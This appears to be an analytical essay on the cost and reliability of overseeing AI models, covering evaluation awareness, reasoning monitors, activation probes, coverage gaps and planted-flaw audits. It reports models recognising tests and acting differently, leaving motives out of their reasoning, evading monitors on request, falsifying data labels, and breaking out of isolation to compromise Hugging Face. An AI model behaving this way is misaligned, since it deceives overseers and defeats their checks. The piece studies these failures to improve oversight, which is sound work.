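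Giving a model less information during tests, for instance by cutting off the internet, can keep it from recognising them only if the same restriction applies in deployment. Vojta and Tomáš point out that if only the deployed model has internet access, that access becomes a reliable sign that the situation is real. They doubt that models doing the most important work can be restricted this way, because that work needs the most information. The advice firm could withhold client histories from its agent to make testing easier, but the agent would then give worse advice.

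### When a model recognises a test

Researchers can't measure *h* directly, but they can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, on "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task. Extra training reduced the rate of covert actions in the model o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might account for some of the fall.

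The September 2026 measurements on Astra are more detailed. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent Codex and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each regenerate the last turn of every conversation, with a language model standing in for the software tools. Because the tasks are real, this imitates deployment much better than an invented scenario does. A judge model asked which of two versions of a task was the original picked the Astra simulation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models.

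OpenAI's monitor raised 53% fewer flags for Astra than for Sol at severity 3 or above, where severity 3 covers actions such as deleting someone's data without asking. If Astra had behaved well only where it recognised a test, removing those tasks should shrink the gap. When OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, the gap at severity 3 was about 57%. This is decent evidence that the improvement is real, but the check can only rule out test recognition that the models wrote down, and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that much test recognition goes unwritten.

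Apollo found much higher rates in its own tests of Astra, which used scenarios invented to tempt the model into deception or sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, had reached 27.7% at the second-highest setting. Astra also behaved far better than Sol. In one simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Astra so often recognised that it was being evaluated and testing lasted only three days.

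The trend toward greater evaluation awareness seems to be continuing. thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The post suggests that, without a change of course, it is safe to assume future versions will always be aware of evaluation. That is an extrapolation, and the calculation depends heavily on whether "always" is accurate.

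Suppose a faulty agent recognises a random half of the firm's tests and behaves well in those. Its chance of failing a test drops from 1% to 0.5%, and 500 clean tests lower *p* from 2% to about 0.17% instead of 0.013%. The audit is then worth about $33,000. Running 1,000 tests would restore the original result, so random recognition makes testing more expensive but does not set a lower limit on *p*. There is a lower limit only if the agent recognises every test in which its fault would otherwise show. Vojta and Tomáš expect this of a strategic system, because the situations in which it would misbehave are the hardest to stage. A recognition rate of 50% is therefore compatible with an *h* that is close to zero or large.

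A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises with internet access apparently left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake, those 60 runs are weak evidence of what it would do to a real target.

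### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Reading a model's written reasoning can make tests and logs far more informative, because it may reveal a bad motive behind an action that looks innocent. For example, an agent that performs badly on purpose looks just like one that can't do the task, unless its reasoning shows the intent. When the reasoning leaves out the motive, a monitor can judge only the actions, and for some faults *q* then falls almost to zero.

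OpenAI tests how much a monitor can infer by giving one model a task, letting a second model (the monitor) read some or all of the record, and asking the monitor a question with a known answer. In some tests, OpenAI changes the task, for example by adding a hint, and asks the monitor whether the change influenced the first model's answer. The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor catches (*s*) with the share of negative cases it clears (1 − *f*).

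A monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out or softened the evidence. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it persisted on a set of health questions. There, the change OpenAI had introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the change. Similarly, if a corrupted document led the advice firm's agent to favour a product, the agent's reasoning might contain only a sensible-looking case for that product.

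OpenAI also tested whether models can control their reasoning on request by having them solve problems while following a rule about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

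Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it told the model to try, which doesn't establish that Astra would do so unasked. In the same tests, monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught far more than those that read only the reasoning, and a specialised monitor with the full record missed very little. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it can conceal only the reasoning it can do without writing anything down. But Astra can do much more without writing than earlier models could. According to thezvi, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

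In the Codex simulation, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and Sol received 73. This shows a similar difference in misbehaviour only if the monitor's detection rate, *s*, was the same for both models. The rate may have been lower for Astra, because the monitor judged misbehaviour largely from the written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating material than Sol's. If Astra's rate were half of Sol's, the true numbers would be almost equal. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since deleting data or disabling a monitor is visible in the actions.

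OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, calls for auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning. The system card lists activation monitoring as one possibility. The decline in readable reasoning raises *h*, so an inside check could be worth more, provided that it detects the faults the reasoning no longer exposes.

### Tens of millions of cases without a serious alert

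Logs from real use avoid some of the problems with staged tests, and there can be vastly more of them. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task), according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

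Statisticians have a simple way to turn a count of zero into a bound, known as the rule of three. Suppose that a share *r* of cases contain a serious event and that the monitor flags a share *s* of those events. The probability that *N* independent cases produce no alert is (1 − *rs*)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−*Nrs*). This falls to 5% when *Nrs* is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, the event rate is no higher than about

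3 / (*Ns*)

Assuming *N* is 20 million and *s* is 0.8, the bound is about one event in 5.3 million trajectories. If the monitor catches only 1% of such events, the bound rises to one in 67,000. The Codex simulation, which also produced no flag at the highest severity, gives a bound of about one in 18,000 even with perfect detection, because it contained far fewer cases.

A bound of one in 5.3 million still allows for 3.75 serious events over another 20 million trajectories. For any *N*, the bound allows for 3/*s* serious events over the next *N* trajectories. A company that runs as much traffic next year as it watched this year therefore can't rule out a few serious events from a clean record alone. Whether that is tolerable depends on *L*.

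The value of *s* is the weak point. IT Brief UK reports OpenAI's claim that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others they did not report. This is useful, but employees report only what they notice, and what a person notices is probably easier for a monitor to catch too. For coherent scheming, which would include efforts to avoid detection, *s* could be much lower than for careless mistakes. The cases are also less independent than the formula requires, since many come from the same people working on the same code.

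The rule of three bounds how often something happens in traffic like that already observed. Even with a perfect monitor, it would not bound the probability that the model has a hidden flaw, because a flaw is a property of the model, and all 20 million trajectories came from a handful of models. Like the advice firm's three clean months, the trajectories are no evidence against a flaw whose trigger never appeared.

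To bound the chance of a hidden flaw by counting, auditors would have to count models. If they inspected 20 independently trained models with a method that never missed a flaw, and found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 15% on the share of such models that are flawed. This bound is far weaker than one in 5.3 million, but it addresses the advice firm's question of how likely a model is to have a hidden flaw.

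### Coverage and the Hugging Face incident

A monitor also detects nothing in traffic it doesn't read. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's reasoning monitors were then running on many of its major training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding use, but not on these tests.

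The effective detection rate is coverage multiplied by the detection rate on covered cases. Coverage was zero for the tests in question, so the quality of the monitor made no difference. OpenAI calculates that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This suggests that the missing factor was coverage, but the estimate may overstate how well the system would detect a new kind of incident, because OpenAI had by then used hindsight from its investigation to improve its monitoring for this type of behaviour.

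Coverage here has to mean the share of bad events that occur where the monitor is running, which can be very different from the share of traffic. Suppose the advice firm monitors all of its agent's conversations with clients but not the overnight jobs that carry out transfers, and that those jobs are 5% of the agent's work. If the monitor catches 80% of what it reads, the firm might put its effective detection rate at 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. But if half of all bad actions happen in the overnight jobs, the true figure is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. (These are assumptions as well.)

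At OpenAI, too, the unmonitored tests were the more dangerous setting. They ran without many of the protections on the company's public products. In a test it built after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The five months of clean coding logs came from a very different setting, so no one could have used them to foresee the danger in the unmonitored tests.

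An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. An OpenAI team had noticed early signs of the trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant those signs were. The effective rate must therefore also be multiplied by the probability that someone responds in time. If that were 75%, the advice firm's 40% would fall to 30%. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule makes a timely response more likely, but it also raises *H*, because a false alarm that staff cannot disprove in time now stops legitimate work.

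## Activation probes and text monitors on live traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out that having one language model check every interaction of another, comparably capable model could double the cost of running the system. That gives operators a reason to leave some traffic unmonitored, and the Hugging Face incident began in unmonitored traffic. An activation probe is cheap enough to run on every query, but it usually misses more than a good text monitor does, so the operator has to decide which queries to send to a text monitor as well.

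### How a probe turns activations into an alarm

To build a probe, developers run labelled texts through the model they want to monitor and save the activations from one or more layers. They then train the probe, adjusting its weights but not the model's, until the bad texts tend to score high and the good ones low.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes a typical probe, built to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of short texts, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in four languages. They then removed texts that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor", which left about 8,000. The probe monitored Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, by reading layer 31 of 80, which had done well in trials on the training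 data.

At that layer, the model computes 8,192 numbers for each token. The probe has two weights for each number, one for scoring how high-stakes the token looks and one for setting how much the token counts toward the overall score. The study estimates that this takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text monitor with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many.

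This comparison excludes the compute needed to obtain the activations. That is fair on live traffic, where the model already produces them, but not for old logs, because the operator would have to run the text through the model again.

A single ordinary probe adds almost no memory, but memory could become a problem for an operator who wants many at once. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 classifiers alongside the model Gemma-2-9B, and the system kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. These classifiers were unusually compact, each a short logical rule over a few features of the activations, so a thousand ordinary probes would take more memory. The method also averaged only about 80% accuracy over 24 tasks.

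Developers also have to choose how to combine the scores of individual tokens, which matters a lot in long texts. Suppose a probe averages the token scores and flags any text with an average above zero, and that harmless tokens score −1 and dangerous ones score 8. If ten tokens in a 20-token message are dangerous, the average is 3.5 and the probe flags the message. If the same ten tokens appear in a 1,000-token document, the average is −0.91 and the probe does not flag it.

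Taking the highest token score instead would catch the document. But then a single harmless token that scores 8 would also trigger an alarm, and a longer document has more chances to contain one. A compromise is to average the scores over a sliding window of ten tokens and take the highest average. The dangerous passage still scores 8, while the window around the stray token averages −0.1 and doesn't trigger an alarm.

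### How much probes miss

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested probes on about 6,500 texts from six collections, including medical notes and records of tool use. When each was set to flag 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts and the best text monitor caught 55%. On AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, the probe did about as well as medium-sized text monitors.

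Adding as few as 32 training examples from the setting where the probe would run improved its performance significantly. With more examples, it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B used as a text monitor, but this comparison favours the probe because the text monitors didn't get the same extra training.

Live traffic is probably harder for both activation probes and text monitors than the test texts were, because an operator can't discard ambiguous conversations. GPT-4o labelled the training and test texts, and the researchers discarded those it found ambiguous.

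In a Gemini study published in January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to identify because security professionals ask similar questions for good reasons. The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, and tested them on several kinds of prompt, including ordinary long prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For each probe design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

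The table gives error rates for five probes and two language models used as text monitors. "FA" (false alarm) is the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, and "miss" is the percentage of harmful requests that got through.

| Classifier | FA: ordinary short prompts | FA: harmless security questions | FA: ordinary long prompts | Miss: short requests | Miss: long requests | Miss: multi-turn requests | Weighted error |
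|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, long inputs in training | 0.6 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| Sliding-window probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe, short inputs only | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
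| Highest-token probe | 0.3 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.35 |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |

The simpler designs did poorly on long inputs, as the token example suggests. The averaging probe missed 99% of harmful requests in long prompts but only 14% in short ones. The probe that used the highest token scores caught nearly all the harmful requests in long prompts, but it also flagged almost 8% of ordinary long prompts.

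Adding long examples to the training data fixed the problem but raised the training cost 22-fold, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training machines' memory. The sliding-window probe came close to the same accuracy without long training examples, so it is the cheaper fix for most developers.

The sliding-window probe still missed 26% of conversations that turned harmful over several messages, about twice Flash's miss rate. The training set contained only 41 such conversations, so more data might help.

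The study's text claims that one probe outperforms all the language models, but in its results Flash and Pro have lower weighted error than every probe. The error bars are wide, so it is safer to call their performance comparable. The ranking also changes with the weights, which here count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss.

### What rare bad cases do to these figures

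In the high-stakes study, half the test texts were high-stakes. On that mixture, if a probe catches 43% of bad cases and flags 1% of good ones, about 98% of its flags are correct. If only one interaction in 10,000 is bad, the base-rate effect reduces that share to about 0.43%. For the text monitor that catches 55% of bad cases and also flags 1% of good ones, the share is still only 0.55%.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, make the same point about how researchers score monitors. Misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks built to study it, so a score that depends on the proportion of bad cases can mislead. They instead report the share of bad cases caught at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, if one case in 10,000 were bad, only 0.1% of flags would be correct, even if the monitor caught every bad case.

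Their benchmark also scores timing. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag comes after the agent commits to something harmful and before the agent completes the task. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.99 on the two kinds of misuse, but every monitor timed its flags poorly on one of them. For an irreversible transfer, then, *s* should be the share of bad actions that a monitor catches in time to stop them.

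### When to pay for a second check

A probe that is right in only 0.43% of its flags is too imprecise to be the sole basis for blocking a customer. Its flags can still determine which interactions go to a second, more expensive check, and the calculation for deciding whether to buy an audit also applies to that check.

Let *p* be the probability that an interaction is bad, given the probe's score. Suppose letting a bad interaction through costs *L* = $1,000 and stopping a good one costs *H* = $1. The second check catches *s* = 0.9 of bad interactions, flags *f* = 0.01 of good ones and costs *K* = $0.01. These assumed values apply to a single interaction, not the whole system. Without a second check, the operator should allow the interaction if *p* is below *H*/(*H* + *L*), about 0.1%, and stop it otherwise.

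Below 0.1%, the second check helps by catching bad interactions, just as the audit helped by catching a faulty agent, and its expected saving is *psL* − (1 − *p*)*fH*. Setting this equal to *K* and solving for *p* gives the lower limit for escalation:

(*fH* + *K*) / (*sL* + *fH*) = 0.02 / 900.01, or about 0.0022%

Above 0.1%, it helps by clearing good interactions. Its expected saving there is (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*H* − *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, which equals *K* at the upper limit:

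((1 − *f*)*H* − *K*) / ((1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *f*)*H*) = 0.98 / 100.99, or about 0.97%

The operator should therefore allow interactions below 0.0022%, escalate those between 0.0022% and 0.97%, and stop those above 0.97% without paying for a second check. The second check is most valuable near 0.1%, where it costs one cent and saves about 89 cents.

With one bad interaction in 10,000, the average *p* is 0.01%, which is already inside the escalation range, so without a probe the operator should send every interaction to the second check. The probe is useful only if its result moves some interactions out of that range.

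The 43% probe, with its alarm set at a 1% false-alarm rate, doesn't move *p* outside the range. A flag raises *p* to 0.43% and a pass lowers it to 0.0058%. The operator should run the second check either way, so the probe's result is worth nothing. A pass would have to cut the odds of a bad case to about 22% of their starting value to take an interaction below the lower limit.

A lower alarm threshold can achieve that. The high-stakes study suggests running a probe at a false-alarm rate of 20–40% when its flags only lead to further analysis. Suppose a probe catches 90% of bad cases at a 30% false-alarm rate. The table compares the options for a million interactions, 100 of them bad, ignoring the cost of building the probe and assuming that the two checks' errors are independent.

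| Arrangement | Bad interactions stopped | Good interactions stopped | Second checks | Total cost, including misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Stop whatever the 43% probe flags | 43 | 9,999 | 0 | $67,000 |
| Second check on the 43% probe's flags | 39 | 100 | 10,042 | $61,500 |
| Second check on everything | 90 | 9,999 | 1,000,000 | $30,000 |
| Second check on the 90% probe's flags | 81 | 3,000 | 300,060 | $25,000 |

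In a first check, catching bad interactions matters more than avoiding false alarms. The probe that catches 43% of them sends only 1% of interactions to the second check, so that check costs very little, but the 57 bad interactions the probe misses cost $57,000. The probe that catches 90% sends 30 times as many interactions to the second check and cuts the total cost by more than half.

Operators with a fixed budget for second checks, rather than a price for each one, can raise *K* in the formula until the escalated interactions fit the budget. At an effective *K* of $0.08, for example, the lower limit rises to 0.01%. The high-stakes study cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who treat this budget problem formally for several monitors at once.

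### Two-stage systems at Google and Anthropic

The Gemini study used the same three-way rule. Prompts with low probe scores passed, prompts with high scores counted as harmful, and Flash judged the rest. To find the two cutoffs, the researchers started with a system that sent every prompt to Flash. They then let the probe decide the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts, beginning with those where relying on the probe added the least error per Flash call avoided.

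The combined system had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about 1/50 as much. Beyond the system's most accurate setting, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. Most of the error bars overlap, though, so the evidence is stronger for equal accuracy at a much lower cost than for better accuracy.

The study gives the share of prompts that went to Flash at the most accurate setting as 8% in one passage and about 3% in an appendix. If those prompts were of average length, 8% would mean about 1/12 of Flash's cost and 3% about 1/33. The 1/50 figure may refer to a different setting, or the prompts that reached Flash may have been shorter than average. Any of these fractions would be a large saving.

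Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system Anthropic built to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They started with an "exchange classifier", a text monitor that reads each response together with the prompt that produced it. It was more robust than Anthropic's previous system but used 50% more compute.

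They first put a text monitor about a third of the size in front of the larger one, and it passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4. The small monitor accounted for 77% of the remaining computation because it still read all the traffic.

Replacing the small monitor with a probe removed most of that compute. If a full check by the larger monitor uses 1 unit of compute, the two text monitors use 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units per exchange. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the new total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction from the two steps together, of which the probe contributes only this eightfold part.

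This probe reads every layer of the model and updates its score as the model generates text, so the system can interrupt a response partway through. Scoring unfinished responses makes training harder, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe's score was highest, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single token couldn't trigger an alarm. For escalated exchanges, the final score combines the probe's score and the text monitor's in nearly equal parts.

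Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which recorded what the system would have done without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic. The paper compares this with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but the exchange classifier flagged 0.038%, so the new system uses less computing than that classifier without reducing flags. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

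Anthropic paid red-teamers to try to defeat the system, and they found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. They had found two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. These failures are too few to show that the new system is more robust than the exchange classifier, but they give no sign that it is much worse.

### What the escalation rule needs

The rule requires a probability, but a probe's score usually isn't one. In the high-stakes study, the probes tended to underestimate the stakes, and their scores matched the true frequencies particularly poorly on two of the test datasets.

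Even if a probe's scores are accurate on its test data, they need adjusting for live traffic. Suppose half of all test cases are bad, as are half of the test cases that score 50%. If only one live interaction in 10,000 is bad, a score of 50% corresponds to a *p* of 0.01%. The escalation range of 0.0022% to 0.97% then corresponds to scores between about 18% and 99%. An operator who used the scores without adjusting them would stop almost every interaction that scored above 1%.

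To check the lower limit against real traffic, an operator must label about 135,000 low-scoring interactions by hand and find no bad ones. By the rule of three, that gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.0022% of all low-scoring interactions are bad. The Gemini researchers avoided the need for exact probabilities by choosing cutoffs directly on labelled validation data, but their method still depends on how closely those data resemble live traffic.

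The high-stakes study sent cases to its text monitor if their scores were among the closest to the median. This makes sense when half the cases are high-stakes. In live traffic with one bad case in 10,000, the median interaction is almost certainly harmless, so escalating cases near the median would waste most of the budget. The researchers advise against using this selection method in deployment.

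The rule also assumes that *s* and *f* hold for the interactions that reach the second check. Suppose the second check catches 90% of all bad interactions but only 30% of those inside the escalation range, because those interactions confuse both checks. The range then shrinks to between about 0.0067% and 0.14%. If the second check made the same mistakes as the probe, it would add no value.

Some evidence suggests that probes and text monitors make different mistakes. One probe in the high-stakes study flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it once the researchers removed the word "emergency". A language model that reads the whole message has a good chance of classifying it correctly.

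Cunningham and colleagues found, on about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to defeat their classifiers, that the probe's scores were less correlated with a text monitor's than two text monitors' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one text monitor also worked better than combining two text monitors, although the researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data. Equal weights did nearly as well, which makes the result more believable.

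### Monitoring the model's own conduct

The monitors in all three studies detect dangerous requests or contexts, and none of the studies tests whether a model is flawed. At the advice firm, almost every conversation about a client's savings is high-stakes, so a high-stakes probe that had learned only to recognise the subject would give a sound agent and a poisoned one the same score. The probe could help the firm choose which conversations to inspect more closely, but finding a hidden flaw calls for an audit of the whole model.

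Developers can train probes on misbehaviour instead, if they have labelled examples of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own models. Activation classifiers run on every token the model produces and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last. The investigators check the model's tool actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

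OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. The classifiers should use very little of this, so most of the 20% presumably goes to the investigators. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to the computing used by the model it guarded. If the baseline in Anthropic's later comparison had a similar overhead, Anthropic's production system would add less than 1%.

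The difference may reflect the task, since an investigator that has to understand hours of an agent's work must read far more than a classifier judging one exchange. OpenAI probably also adds to the overhead by setting low alarm thresholds and sending the highest-risk traffic straight to a language-model reviewer. The company promised more details in a later post.

Whether 20% is too much depends on *L*. Suppose monitoring $1m of model activity costs $200,000 and an undetected incident would cost $100m. The monitoring then pays for itself if it lowers the probability of such an incident by more than 0.2 percentage points. A reduction that large seems plausible for agents with hacking skills and network access, but not for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

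### How much traffic justifies building a probe

The earlier break-even volume of 100 million interactions assumed a $100,000 probe that replaced every text check. A more conservative estimate assumes that building and validating a probe costs $300,000, a text check still costs $0.001, and the probe escalates 8% of queries to the text monitor. The probe then avoids 92% of the text checks and saves $0.00092 per query, so it breaks even at about 326 million queries.

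The break-even volume changes little across the escalation rates in the Gemini study. At 3% instead of 8%, it is 309 million, but it would be about 429 million if the probe had to escalate 30%.

The length of each record matters more. Using a text monitor to read a long record of an agent's work might cost $0.05, and at that price the probe breaks even after about 6.5 million records. A company with coding agents that run for hours could therefore justify a probe at a much lower volume than a company with a simple chatbot.

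Most of the assumed $300,000 fixed cost would pay for people's time rather than computing. In the high-stakes study, training a probe took up to two hours on one GPU once the activations were available, and computing for the whole project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments.

The break-even volume is also valid only if the two-stage system catches as many bad cases as the text monitor would alone. With one bad case in 10,000 and *L* = $1,000, each percentage point of detection rate is worth $0.001 per query. Losing one point would therefore more than cancel the $0.00092 saving, at any query volume. If bad cases were a hundred times rarer, the same loss would cost $0.00001 per query and the probe would still save money.

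When the operator replaces the monitored model, the old probe's weights no longer fit because the new model computes different activations. A text monitor can read the new model's output straight away, though the operator should still test it, since the new model may leave more out of its written reasoning. If a new probe costs $300,000 each time, every model has to handle 326 million queries before its successor arrives for the probe to break even. That is about 0.9 million queries a day for a model that stays in service for a year, and 2.7 million a day for one that lasts four months.

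In practice, rebuilding should cost less, because the developers can run the same labelled texts through the new model and train a new probe on its activations. If this and the validation cost $100,000, each later model needs only about 109 million queries to break even. Training the model against the probe can also make the probe less accurate.

At a million interactions a year, the advice firm would take 326 years to recover the cost of its own probe. The model's provider could spread the same cost over all the model's customers, so the firm would do better to ask the provider for probe scores than to build its own probe.

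## Inspecting the model itself: what audits cost and find

The figures used so far for the advice firm's audit are assumptions: a detection rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and, in most examples, a price of $0.5m. Researchers test how well audits work by planting a flaw in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. The results give some evidence about the detection rate and much less about the false-alarm rate. None of these experiments gives a price for an audit, so the firm has to estimate it from the cost of each part.

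### The steps of an audit

Auditors form hypotheses about what might be wrong with a model, search for evidence, test the most likely explanation by changing something, and report the result.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, then had an AI agent investigate them. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared when a conversation turned to specific legislation. By chatting with one such model, the agent identified the behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts. The researchers then gave it the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, so that each number tends to track one recognisable topic. The active topics included AI governance and criticism of governments, which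 led the agent to question the model about AI policy. It then identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts.

Auditors can form a hypothesis without examining the model's internals, starting from incident reports, training documents or faults that other models have had. They can search by examining internals, as they did here, or by sending the model many varied prompts and reading the replies.

Auditors can also test an explanation using either queries or internals. With queries, they change one detail of a prompt, such as the client's employer, and see whether the advice changes. With internals, they can add a chosen direction to the activations (steering), edit the weights, or train the model further. Auditors need some test of this kind after searching the activations, because a model can carry information that it never uses. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what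 they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. In the regulation example, the agent used internals only to search, and confirmed the behaviour with ordinary questions.

Auditors need no further access to the model to write their report, but the access they had earlier in the audit limits what they can claim. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate black-box findings as low-confidence and note that a provider's unannounced update can make those findings impossible to reproduce. An auditor with access to the weights can record a digital fingerprint of them, which ties the findings to one exact version of the model.

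### Internal tools against the best queries

AuditBench compares internal and external tools on the same models. An agent made 16 runs on each model with each tool. In each run, it could write up to 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote varied text fragments, the audited model continued them without the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One had the audited model write the user's next message, and the other supplied the first words of the audited model's reply.

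Five white-box tools did worse on average, and their usefulness depended on how the researchers trained the model. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, then trained the model not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method. On models that learned from documents and received the milder training, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Steering models toward honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on them.

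Even in the regulation example, two of the black-box tools beat the sparse autoencoder, each with 15 successes out of 16. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, had 14.

Another planted behaviour is closer to the advice firm's worry about a hidden trigger. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. Having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

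Some of the white-box failures happened because the agent used the tools poorly. On a model that wrote fixed answers to pass programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out topics about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding and puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the larger, newer models now available to auditors might get more out of the same tools.

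Small networks allow a cleaner comparison. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rose only once a laboratory value passed a threshold. They gave GPT-6 Astra a calculation tool, along with the weights in some runs and only the network's predictions in others. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, with or without the weights. When it had the weights but no tool, it became unreliable on networks of 3,457 weights, far fewer than a typical language model has.

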